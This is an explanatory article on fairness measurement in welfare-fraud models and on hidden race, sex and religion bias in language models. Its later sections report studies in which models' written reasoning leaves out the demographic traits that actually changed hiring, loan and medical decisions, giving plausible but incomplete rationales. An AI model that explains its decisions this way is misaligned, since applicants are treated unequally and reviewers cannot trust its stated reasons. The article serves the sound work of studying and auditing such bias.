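| False positive share | Innocent flagged people, among all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Innocent people, among the flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

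The model flagged innocent non-Dutch applicants 1.7 times as often as innocent Dutch ones, but its flags were more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch. Either group could therefore use the same counts to argue that the model treats them unfairly, depending on the measure they choose.

### Why the measures disagree

The measures are tied together by arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that is truly worth investigating, and let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of those people whom the model flags. The model then rightly flags *p* × TPR of the group and wrongly flags (1 − *p*) × FPR. Among the people it flags, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is FDR/(1 − FDR), so

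FDR/(1 − FDR) = (1 − *p*) × FPR / (*p* × TPR).

Rearranging gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equivalent formula. The published Amsterdam figures are enough to work out the missing terms. The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the innocent ones, so the innocent are 17.68/43.88, or 40.3%, of the group, and *p* is 59.7%. It flagged 53.04% of the group in total, so it correctly flagged 53.04 − 17.68 = 35.36%, and the true positive rate is 35.36/59.7, or 59.2%. For Dutch applicants, *p* is 47.0% and the true positive rate is 44.4%.

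| Group | *p*/(1 − *p*) | FDR/(1 − FDR) | TPR | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch | 1.482 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.439 |
| Dutch | 0.888 | 0.656 | 0.444 | 0.258 |

The products match the published false positive rates, apart from rounding. They have to, because all the terms come from the same counts, so the match shows only that the figures are consistent.

The formula is more useful for asking what a fairer model could achieve. If the city had made the false discovery rate and the true positive rate the same for both groups, the groups' false positive rates would still differ by a factor of 1.482/0.888, or 1.67, because their base rates, *p*, differ. All three measures can be the same for both groups only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes (leaving aside a model that flags nobody).

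In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for models that output probabilities. They required scores to be calibrated within each group. They also required the two groups to have the same average score among people who have the predicted outcome, and the same average among people who don't. No method can satisfy all of these conditions, apart from the same two exceptions. The proof also applies to human decision-makers.

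This arithmetic also explains a dispute about COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that produced the scores in the COMPAS dataset of criminal records. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both findings. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a label that was equally reliable for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

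Which measure matters most depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty for innocent people differs between the two groups by that amount times the gap in false positive rates. If an investigation in Amsterdam delayed payment by four weeks, the 18-point gap would make innocent non-Dutch applicants wait about five days longer on average.

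Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The aim was sensible, but this measure understates the disparity. The false positive share differed by about 30% between the groups, while the false positive rate differed by 70%, because the non-Dutch group in the data had fewer innocent people to flag. At these base rates, a model with equal false positive shares would still flag innocent non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as often as innocent Dutch ones.

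All of this assumes that the labels are correct, but the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Suppose investigators had wrongly labelled 100 of every 597 "investigation-worthy" non-Dutch applicants, and the model had flagged those 100 at the same rate as the rest. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would then be 44.5% instead of 33.3%. That would put it above the Dutch rate, reversing the only measure on which Dutch applicants did worse. The mislabelling would not show up in the model's curves or error counts, because both depend on the same labels.

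### The reweighting and the pilot

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting its training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. In an invented example with 100 past cases from each group, 60 non-Western and 40 Western cases deserved investigation. Weighting each of those 60 by 5/6 and each of those 40 by 5/4 makes both sets count as 50 cases. The remaining 40 non-Western cases are weighted by 5/4 and the remaining 60 Western cases by 5/6, so they also count as 50 each. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the training data, so features that stand in for nationality are less useful to the model.

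On the city's test applications, this brought Western and non-Western applicants to almost the same false positive share. The model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023.

In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, although the first version had been biased against men. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, though it was meant to flag fewer, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot.

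The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If 7% of 1,000 applicants deserve investigation and the model keeps its initial error rates for Dutch applicants, it will flag 31 people rightly and about 240 wrongly, so 89% of its flags will be mistakes. Lighthouse Reports reasonably suggests that the city could have raised the score needed for a flag.

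The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighted model had looked balanced on earlier applications, so either the applicants or the investigators' judgements had changed, or the difference was partly due to chance. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of them, a difference of 22% or more between the sexes would occur by chance about one time in ten. The city still could not rule out discrimination. De Koning, who managed the pilot, said another year of testing might have helped.

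The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, on a Dutch government website, still contains favourable claims about the model, although it marks the model as out of use. According to the entry, last changed in September 2025, the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and identifies applications worth investigating better than staff do.

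### Improving one measure need not worsen another

The reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives but widened the gap in false discovery rates. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the mathematics when it compares this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. The formula rules out equality on every measure at once, but if a model is far from equality on all of them, there is room to narrow every gap.

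The table compares Smart Check's first version with an invented model with almost the same base rates, 60% and 47%. Each cell lists the non-Dutch figure, the Dutch figure, and the gap between them in percentage points.

| Measure | First version of Smart Check | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0%, 34.6% (18.5) | 40.0%, 36.9% (3.1) |
| False positive rate | 43.9%, 25.9% (18.0) | 25.0%, 20.9% (4.1) |
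| False positive share | 17.7%, 13.7% (4.0) | 10.0%, 11.1% (1.1) |
| False discovery rate | 33.3%, 39.6% (6.3) | 25.0%, 30.0% (5.0) |
| True positive rate | 59.2%, 44.4% (14.8) | 50.0%, 55.0% (5.0) |

Every gap is smaller in the invented model, and none exceeds five points. But this model also separates the two kinds of application better. A team that can't improve its model and only moves the cut-offs will often face the trade-off that Lighthouse Reports describes.

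Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, searched systematically for such combinations. When they allowed gaps of up to five points in the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the reliability of a flag, they found many solutions for groups whose base rates differed by less than 20 points. This is compatible with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which also covers approximate fairness. Under the theorem, the data must approach one of the two exceptions as the permitted gap shrinks towards zero, but with a gap of five points the data can still be well away from both.

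Bell and colleagues are less convincing on whether anyone could build these models. In their tests on real data, they used the known outcomes to pick a set of people that met all the conditions. This proves that a fair selection exists, but a deployer has to select people before learning the outcomes. Even with the outcomes known, Bell and colleagues sometimes found no suitable selection of any size, as with a German exam in Ukraine where the base rates were 27.0% for rural students and 8.6% for urban ones.

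### What the readable model contributed

Smart Check's readability did help people scrutinise it. Journalists could make up an applicant and see how the model would score them. People can argue about whether a model should use a feature only if they can name that feature. In this case, a council of welfare recipients and advocates, which opposed the project, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age.

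But the bias findings all came from counting the correct and incorrect flags in each group, and the city could have produced the same figures for a model that nobody could interpret. A list of features without nationality may even have been falsely reassuring, since the first version left nationality out and still wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as people with a Western one.

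The counts also cover only the groups that somebody thinks to compare. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, and that reweighting for nationality had made this worse. The city had missed the problem because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could look fair to migrants and to women but still be unfair to migrant women. He was right that such biases are hard to detect, because each subgroup is small. Two sexes, four age bands, three kinds of nationality and three kinds of parenthood make 72 combinations. A pilot of 1,600 applications has an average of 22 people in each, and far fewer whom the model wrongly flagged.

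The city also counted its caseworkers' mistakes, which deployers rarely do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to the caseworkers' process, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist formerly on the team, complained that this was "a bit like no decision".

### How leaving out a protected attribute creates a proxy

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, use an invented lender to show how a model can learn to discriminate without any protected attribute. Some clerks set interest rates by the formula

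rate = base − salary − race,

where salary and race are scores with an average of zero, and the race score is positive for white applicants. The clerks ignore the applicant's neighbourhood. A developer trains a model on their decisions but removes race, as the law requires. If neighbourhood has a correlation *r* with race, and neither is correlated with salary, the model learns

rate = base − salary − *r* × neighbourhood.

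With a correlation (*r*) of 0.5, neighbourhood now has half the weight that race had, although neighbourhood played no part in the original decisions. How much discrimination remains also depends on how much the groups differ in neighbourhood. If all the scores have the same spread, the gap between the two groups' average neighbourhood scores is *r* times the gap between their race scores. The racial gap in interest rates is then *r*² times the clerks' gap, which is 25% of it at a correlation of 0.5 and 81% at 0.9.

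A feature attribution for this model would correctly give race a score of zero, because race is not an input, but that would not show that the model is fair. Even when a protected attribute is an input, its score can be low because the model also relies on several features correlated with it. A reviewer who looks for a high race score will miss bias that works through other features, just as the people who judged loan decisions missed bias that worked through an applicant's university.

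Finding a proxy doesn't prove that a decision is unfair. Grabowicz and colleagues note that US law allows decisions to use some features linked to a protected attribute if they serve a genuine business need. They mention graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were admitted less often than men overall because they applied to departments with lower admission rates. Department was related to sex, but courts or regulators may accept it as a reason. An explanation can show a deployer that the decision depends on the department, but not whether the law should allow it.

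### Tracing a gap to particular features

Attribution is more useful once someone has found a gap between groups, because it can show which features produced it. This is especially simple with a glass-box model like Smart Check. The deployer averages each feature's contribution within each group and subtracts. These figures are invented:

| Feature | Average contribution, group A | Average contribution, group B | Part of the gap |
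|---|---|---|---|
| Number of addresses | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Assets | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Earlier benefits | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Total | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Most of the gap comes from the number of addresses, so the deployer should ask whether that feature is a good reason to investigate anyone. Earlier benefits slightly offset the gap, so removing them from the model would widen it.

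Equal average scores don't guarantee equal decisions, however. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) includes a proof that a model can flag two groups at different rates even when each feature's attributions have the same distribution in both. Suppose two features each add 1 or −1 to the score, equally often, and the model flags anyone who scores above 1. In group A the two features always agree, so half the people score 2 and the rest −2. In group B they always cancel, so everyone scores 0. The average score and the distribution of each feature's attributions are the same in both groups, but the model flags half of group A and nobody in group B.

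Conversely, if one feature counts against women and another counts equally against men, the model may select women and men at the same rate even though a feature-by-feature comparison shows two large differences.

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, avoid the first problem by dividing the gap in decisions itself among the features. They calculate each group's selection rate with different subsets of the features, then use Shapley values to average what each feature adds to the gap. The same method works for false positive rates and other error rates. On US census records used to predict who has a high income, age and weekly working hours put women at a disadvantage in most versions of their calculation, while marital status put men at a disadvantage.

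They also show why the breakdown matters for repair. Suppose income raises the acceptance rates of both men and women, but raises men's more. Reducing its influence narrows the gap by lowering both rates. If marital status raises men's rate and lowers women's, reducing its influence narrows the gap by accepting fewer men and more women. A deployer who wants to help women, and not just narrow the gap, would start with marital status.

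A deployer needs to know each person's group to work out how much each feature contributes to a gap in selection rates. For a gap in error rates, it also needs each person's true outcome. Amsterdam had both kinds of data and a model that anyone could read, so it was in an unusually good position to find out which of the 15 features were responsible for such gaps.

Any of these methods assumes an honest builder, because someone determined to hide discrimination can make a model's explanations look clean.

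### Changing one trait at a time in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The model's 315 inputs included age, gender and Dutch language skills. It combined 500 decision trees, too many for anyone to read. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code through records requests, and the city accidentally disclosed the training data as well.

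The journalists used an intervention test. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran the model on both. They did the same for other traits, and also compared people using the unaltered data.

| Trait | Comparing people as they were | Changing only the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
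| Being a parent | Over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7 | By a factor of 1.09, for one child |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |

One column shows the effect of changing a trait alone, and the other compares real groups of people. Changing gender alone made women 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the cut-off, which proves that the model used a protected attribute. The effect looked only half as large in the comparison of real men and women, because other traits associated with being a woman lowered the scores. For parents, comparing real people made the effect look larger. Parenthood itself mattered little, and most of parents' higher likelihood of scoring above the cut-off came from features associated with it, such as having been in a relationship.

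Language was the clearest proxy. About 20 inputs measured it, so a reviewer who looked at them separately could have underestimated their combined effect. When the journalists changed the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam eventually agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it noted that some Dutch-born residents also have poor literacy.

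Some of the invented people were unrealistic, such as parents over 60 with young children. The training data also contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. This shortage weakens any estimate of how the model would treat young people in practice, but it is an even better reason to distrust the model, which relied on age more than on any other feature.

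Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam could have identified these biases before using the model by examining its input categories. They are surely right about gender and language, since both were input categories. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city paused the model in 2021 after external auditors warned that some of its data could lead to biased results. But Amsterdam examined its categories and removed the obvious problems, and its model was still biased.

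Smart Check would have passed the Rotterdam test, even though its false positive rate was 44% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. Nationality was not an input to Smart Check, so changing only an applicant's nationality could not have changed their score.

In Rotterdam, however, nobody outside the city could calculate such rates. The city withheld the fraud outcomes on privacy grounds, so the journalists could show that being a woman raised a person's score, but not whether the model flagged innocent women more often than innocent men. In Amsterdam, Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to the city, which ran them on the real records and returned only the totals for each group. This required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its own earlier results, but it let outsiders check the error rates without seeing anyone's file.

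## Hidden use of race and sex in language models

The journalists who tested Rotterdam's model could set the sex column to "woman" for everyone in a table and run the model again. A language model reads a CV or a patient's notes as ordinary text, so there is no such column to change. But it can write out its reasons for each decision. If those reasons always included what the decision depended on, a deployer would hardly need any other explanation.

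### Reasons that leave out race and sex

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether language models use race and sex in hiring decisions. They gave the models real CVs from IT workers and asked whether each candidate should get an interview. They varied the name and pronouns on each CV to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against discrimination.

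With a bare prompt, the warnings kept interview rates for Black and white candidates within about two percentage points of each other. The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared. For Mistral Small 24B, a model whose weights are public, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given Meta's description and answered only yes or no.

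Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The praise for diversity on Meta's page does not seem to explain this, because the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted those passages. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports the same preference for women in five models that read Japanese CVs, again despite an instruction to ignore names and gender.

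When the prompt added only Meta's description, asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told the models to be highly selective. An employer that tested only one of these prompts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and also had GPT-4o read it, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's apparent identity for 63 CVs, but this never appeared in its reasoning.

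One of these CVs described an electrical engineer with a long career in military IT. The model recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, because the skills were "transferable". It rejected the candidate when the name was Todd Baker, because his experience was mostly in government and his CV looked dated. Both answers listed the same two weaknesses. A reviewer who saw only one answer would have found nothing wrong with it.

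A single reversal proves little, because a trivial change of wording can change a close decision. But if reversals happened only by chance, they would not consistently favour the same groups.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful when a model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. Screening a CV doesn't require such steps, and almost any CV offers plausible reasons to accept or reject the candidate. Zhong and colleagues' small models gave useful reasons only after being trained to state the rule they actually used, and a deployer usually can't tell whether a model's training had that effect.

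### Searching for biases that a model doesn't mention

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test for race and gender bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for biases. Their method needs only a model's outputs, so a buyer can use it without access to the model's internals.

The method starts by sorting the test cases into ten groups of similar texts and giving three from each group to a second language model. That model lists attributes that might affect the decision, such as an applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. Its input doesn't include any decisions, so the list can't simply reflect chance patterns in them. For each attribute, the model then writes instructions for adding it to a case and for removing it. Another check discarded 42% of the attributes because their edits also changed something else.

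The model under test then decides both versions of each case. Only the pairs with different decisions count as evidence. Suppose 70 out of 1,000 loan applications succeed only with the attribute and 30 succeed only without it. The attribute has raised the approval rate by 4 percentage points. If it made no difference, these 100 pairs should split about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 70 to 30 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The method uses a stricter threshold when it tests more attributes, because with fifty attributes, at least one is quite likely to look significant by luck.

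Finally, the method drops any attribute that the model gives as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Each remaining attribute is an "unverbalized bias", an influence on decisions that the model's reasoning usually omits.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to seven models, using 1,336 hiring cases, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table gives the main results.

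| Task | Attribute that helped the applicant | Models affected, out of 7 | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Being a woman | 5 | 5.1 points |
| Hiring | Appearing to be Black | 5 | 5.1 points |
| Hiring | Speaking Spanish | 1 | 4.0 points |
| Loans | Being a woman | 5 | 2.8 points |
| Loans | Belonging to an ethnic minority | 2 | 6.0 points |
| Loans | Belonging to a minority religion | 1 | 3.7 points |
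| Loans | Writing proficient English | 3 | 4.8 points |
| Loans | Writing formally | 2 | 4.4 points |
| Admissions | Being a woman | 3 | 6.0 points |
| Admissions | Belonging to a racial minority | 4 | 5.8 points |

Claude Sonnet 4 showed the effect of religion. In one pair of loan applications that differed only by a sentence about religion, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision.

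The results for language are the best argument for an automated search, since an audit limited to race and sex would have missed them. The method can't determine whether using language this way is unfair. A lender might defend a preference for fluent English, but in Rotterdam the language inputs turned out to be a proxy for migrant background.

The method works fairly well on planted biases. The researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain attributes, and the method detected 34 of these 40 biases. When the instructions told the model to state the bias openly, the method correctly dropped all 40. The natural biases are less certain, because the 95% interval around the effect includes zero for about a third of them.

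A deployer should be wary of the 30% rule because it counts a remark that race is irrelevant as giving race as a reason. A model could make such a remark, favour one race anyway and not be flagged. This may have happened with Grok 4.1 Fast, which mentioned demographics far more often than the other models. In admissions it sometimes counted them in an applicant's favour, while in loan decisions it called them irrelevant. Of the 30 biases found in the other six models, 10 were discarded for Grok because it had mentioned the attribute. Mentioning the attribute makes Grok's reasoning more open but doesn't make its decisions fairer. To judge whether a model is fair, and not just whether its reasoning is open, a deployer should look at the effects before the method discards any.

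### Moving race and sex to a midpoint

Tests of outputs can show that a decision depends on race, but they don't change the model. Karvonen and Marks edited the concept directions for race and gender in the activations of four open models while the models ran. Outsiders can't do this with the commercial models because the vendors don't give them access to the activations.

They first collected activations from a set of artificial decision scenarios, some about Black people and some about white people. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the average activations for the two groups at one layer. The race direction *u* is the difference *m*₁ − *m*₂, with each entry divided by how much that entry normally varies, and the result rescaled to length 1. The position of any activation *v* along this direction is the product *v*·*u*. The midpoint between the groups is

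*b* = ½(*m*₁·*u* + *m*₂·*u*),

and the edit replaces *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

Suppose texts about Black candidates average 14 along the race direction and texts about white candidates average 10, so the midpoint is 12. The edit moves a CV at 13 down by 1 and a CV at 9.5 up by 2.5, so both end up at 12. It changes nothing at right angles to the race direction. The researchers made this edit for race and gender, at every layer and for every piece of text the model read.

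A simpler edit is to set the position to zero. In this example, that would move the two CVs by 13 and 9.5, far from any real CV. Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing worked on two of their models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The midpoint edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when a college was the only clue to race. To test this, the researchers removed the names from some CVs and added membership of an alumni network, either for Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or for Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured the Black colleges' alumni, and the edit removed most of this preference, even though its race direction came from scenarios that never mentioned those colleges. This is good evidence that the models treated the college as a sign of race and not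 just of quality.

The edit had some drawbacks. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of all candidates accepted with the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
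| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points after the edit. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't explain the whole of this rise. Closing a 12-point gap between two equal groups by raising the lower one adds only 6 points to the average, and closing an equally large gap between the sexes as well would bring the total to 12 at most. The edit must also have made this model more lenient towards everyone, so an employer that adopted the edited model would have to recheck its hiring standard.

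### A feature for Black patients

Unlike the midpoint edit, sparse autoencoders don't require someone to choose race as the concept. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried them on hospital notes.

Researchers ran discharge summaries through two small language models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and used existing sparse autoencoders to split the activations into about 16,000 features. They then trained a simple classifier to find which features best predicted whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, so the classifier could not rely on explicit mentions alone. The strongest single feature predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

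This feature responded to "African American" and to conditions more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine, incarceration and gunshot wounds. No test of the model's outputs would have shown this association directly, and the feature's public label would not have shown it either. Such public labels came from general text and often misled the researchers. For instance, one feature labeled as relating to vehicle repairs responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

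To see whether the feature affected decisions, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened it while the models read 500 accounts of hospital stays. They asked the models to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain why. The share of "yes" answers about belligerence rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The models usually stated the race they had been steered towards, but none of their explanations gave it as a reason. One cited the patient's stress and anxiety.

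The 51 and 80 points do not measure how much a Black patient's race normally matters, because the researchers chose the steering strength with a score that rewarded a high share of "yes" answers and penalised garbled text. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and arrests, so strengthening it may have added both race and violence to the patient's story. That mixture is concerning in itself, and it makes it impossible to say how much race contributed.

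Removing the feature helped in a simple task, in which the researchers asked the models to invent 500 patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black.

| Condition | No change | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

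Removing features related to race hardly helped in more realistic tasks. The models read a patient's notes and judged whether they pointed to one of these conditions, or read a case and decided whether the patient should get pain medication. Each case had two versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. In all five combinations of task and model, race significantly changed the odds of "yes". The largest change was for fibroids, where the odds were about 1.7 times as high when the patient was Black. Removing all the features related to race, seven in one model and nine in the other, reduced that factor only to about 1.6. In three of the five combinations, removing them had no effect on the gap.

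A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five, though it overcorrected for cocaine abuse. This is the reverse of the hiring results, where instructions failed and an internal edit worked. Differences between the edits may explain much of this. Karvonen and Marks changed a direction at every layer, whereas Ahsan and Wallace removed a handful of features at one layer (removing them at five layers didn't help either). A model that can infer race from many clinical details may also represent it across features that nobody would label "race", and removing those would remove medical information too.

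### Equal decisions, unequal internals

The outputs were biased in all of these cases. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a paper on mortgage lending, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England studied a model whose outputs looked fair.

One experiment tested Gemma-3 12B, a language model from Google, on 1,500 pairs of loan applications created for the test. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with white-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the white-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10. It also approved applicants with higher credit scores more often, as it should, so an ordinary audit would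 pass it.

The two groups' average activations moved apart from layer to layer and came together only in the last one. At its peak, the difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann took approved applications with white-associated names and added a multiple of the average Black–white difference to their activations. When they added 40 times the difference in the middle layers, almost all of the 32 approvals became denials.

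The effect was lopsided, in that steering hardly ever turned a denial into an approval, whichever group the applicant seemed to belong to. In Qwen2.5 14B, another model with equal outputs, steering worked best on applicants with Black-associated names. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering mostly produced incoherent answers.

As a check, the researchers repeated the steering with average differences between names of the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. This suggests that the effect depends on race and not on names as such. But the same-group differences were much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number steered the model less strongly. A better control would have scaled them to the same size as the differences between racial groups.

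Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders to look for the difference in four layers. They found features that were more active for one group than the other, but none had a recognisable connection with race, so a lender that had searched the list of features for "race" would have been falsely reassured. They suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, were too small.

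### Whether fair outputs are enough

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing outputs is not enough. They suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that adding a demographic difference to a model's activations doesn't systematically change its decisions. Gemma-3 would fail that test. Concluding that a lender should therefore consider it unfit assumes that the model represents race, that this representation can change its decisions, that it might do so in a situation the lender will face, and that this possibility is enough to disqualify it.

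The model represents race, but that doesn't show that it relies on race, just as with the scanner in the hip-fracture study. A model that learns about names will also learn who tends to have them, and some legitimate tasks require this knowledge.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether a model can lose its stereotypes and still know which races and genders names are associated with. They asked Gemma-2 9B to match names with races and genders, which it should be able to do. They also asked it to match occupations with races and genders, and counted any uneven spread of answers as bias. They then removed the sparse autoencoder features that contributed most to the model's answers about names. For gender, bias fell by 6.1% and accuracy on names rose by 0.8%. For race, bias fell by 34.2% and accuracy on names fell by 2.1%.

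So recognition and stereotyping are at least partly separate, and a lender has no good reason to demand a model that can't recognise race. But the repair was unreliable. Most of the racial bias remained, and it rose for janitors and carpenters even as it fell for engineers and developers. Another way of choosing features increased racial bias by more than 95%. Shan and Mueller also applied the method that had worked for race and gender to the education that different occupations require. Bias rose by 75.5% because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything. The features they removed mostly responded to formal and technical language, which may also be why Tripathy and Buckmann found no features that were obviously about race.

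A model that represents race less can show more bias. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of Llama 3 70B by asking them to pair the words "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant words, or with weapons and harmless objects. The original version linked "black" with the negative option 64.1% of the time, and the version trained to behave acceptably did so 91.4% of the time. Tests on a smaller Llama 3 suggested that this training had led the model to read "black" as a colour. Inserting activations in which the word clearly meant a race lowered the smaller model's figure from 97.3% to 71.2%. If the model was reading "black" as a colour, it is debatable whether the original answers showed racial bias at all. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the larger model made the negative link only 38.5% of the time. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to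 judge a model's fairness by how little it represents race.

The claim that the representation can change decisions rests on steering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, accepts steering as evidence of influence when its effect is consistent. That evidence is weaker when the push is 40 times the natural difference. With a natural difference of about 1% of the activations' size, the push is about 40% of their size. Suppose some part of the model responds only when an activation's position along the race direction exceeds 20, while real applicants lie between −2 and 2. Steering to 40 would then reverse decisions that no applicant's name could reverse.

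Experiments support this worry. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common ways of editing activations and found that all three produced activations unlike those that occur naturally. Some of these differences are harmless, but others can switch on pathways that the model doesn't otherwise use, and sometimes this produces exactly the result the researcher expected.

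In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The edits that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the changes that normally occur during these tasks, and edits of the natural size did almost nothing. They had picked settings in which strong steering worked well, so their results don't show how common such oversized edits are. In a different task, they changed an intermediate result that a model had stored, and the model usually used the new value in the next step. An edit can therefore reveal what a model uses, but a change in the final answer isn't enough to prove that the model normally uses what was edited.

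The mortgage experiment already tests a difference in activations of natural size, because changing the name on an application produces that difference at every layer. Across 1,500 pairs, changing the name produced no overall preference for either group. The midpoint edit in the hiring study is better evidence that a model relies on race or sex, because it moved activations only to a point between the two groups and the gap in decisions nearly disappeared.

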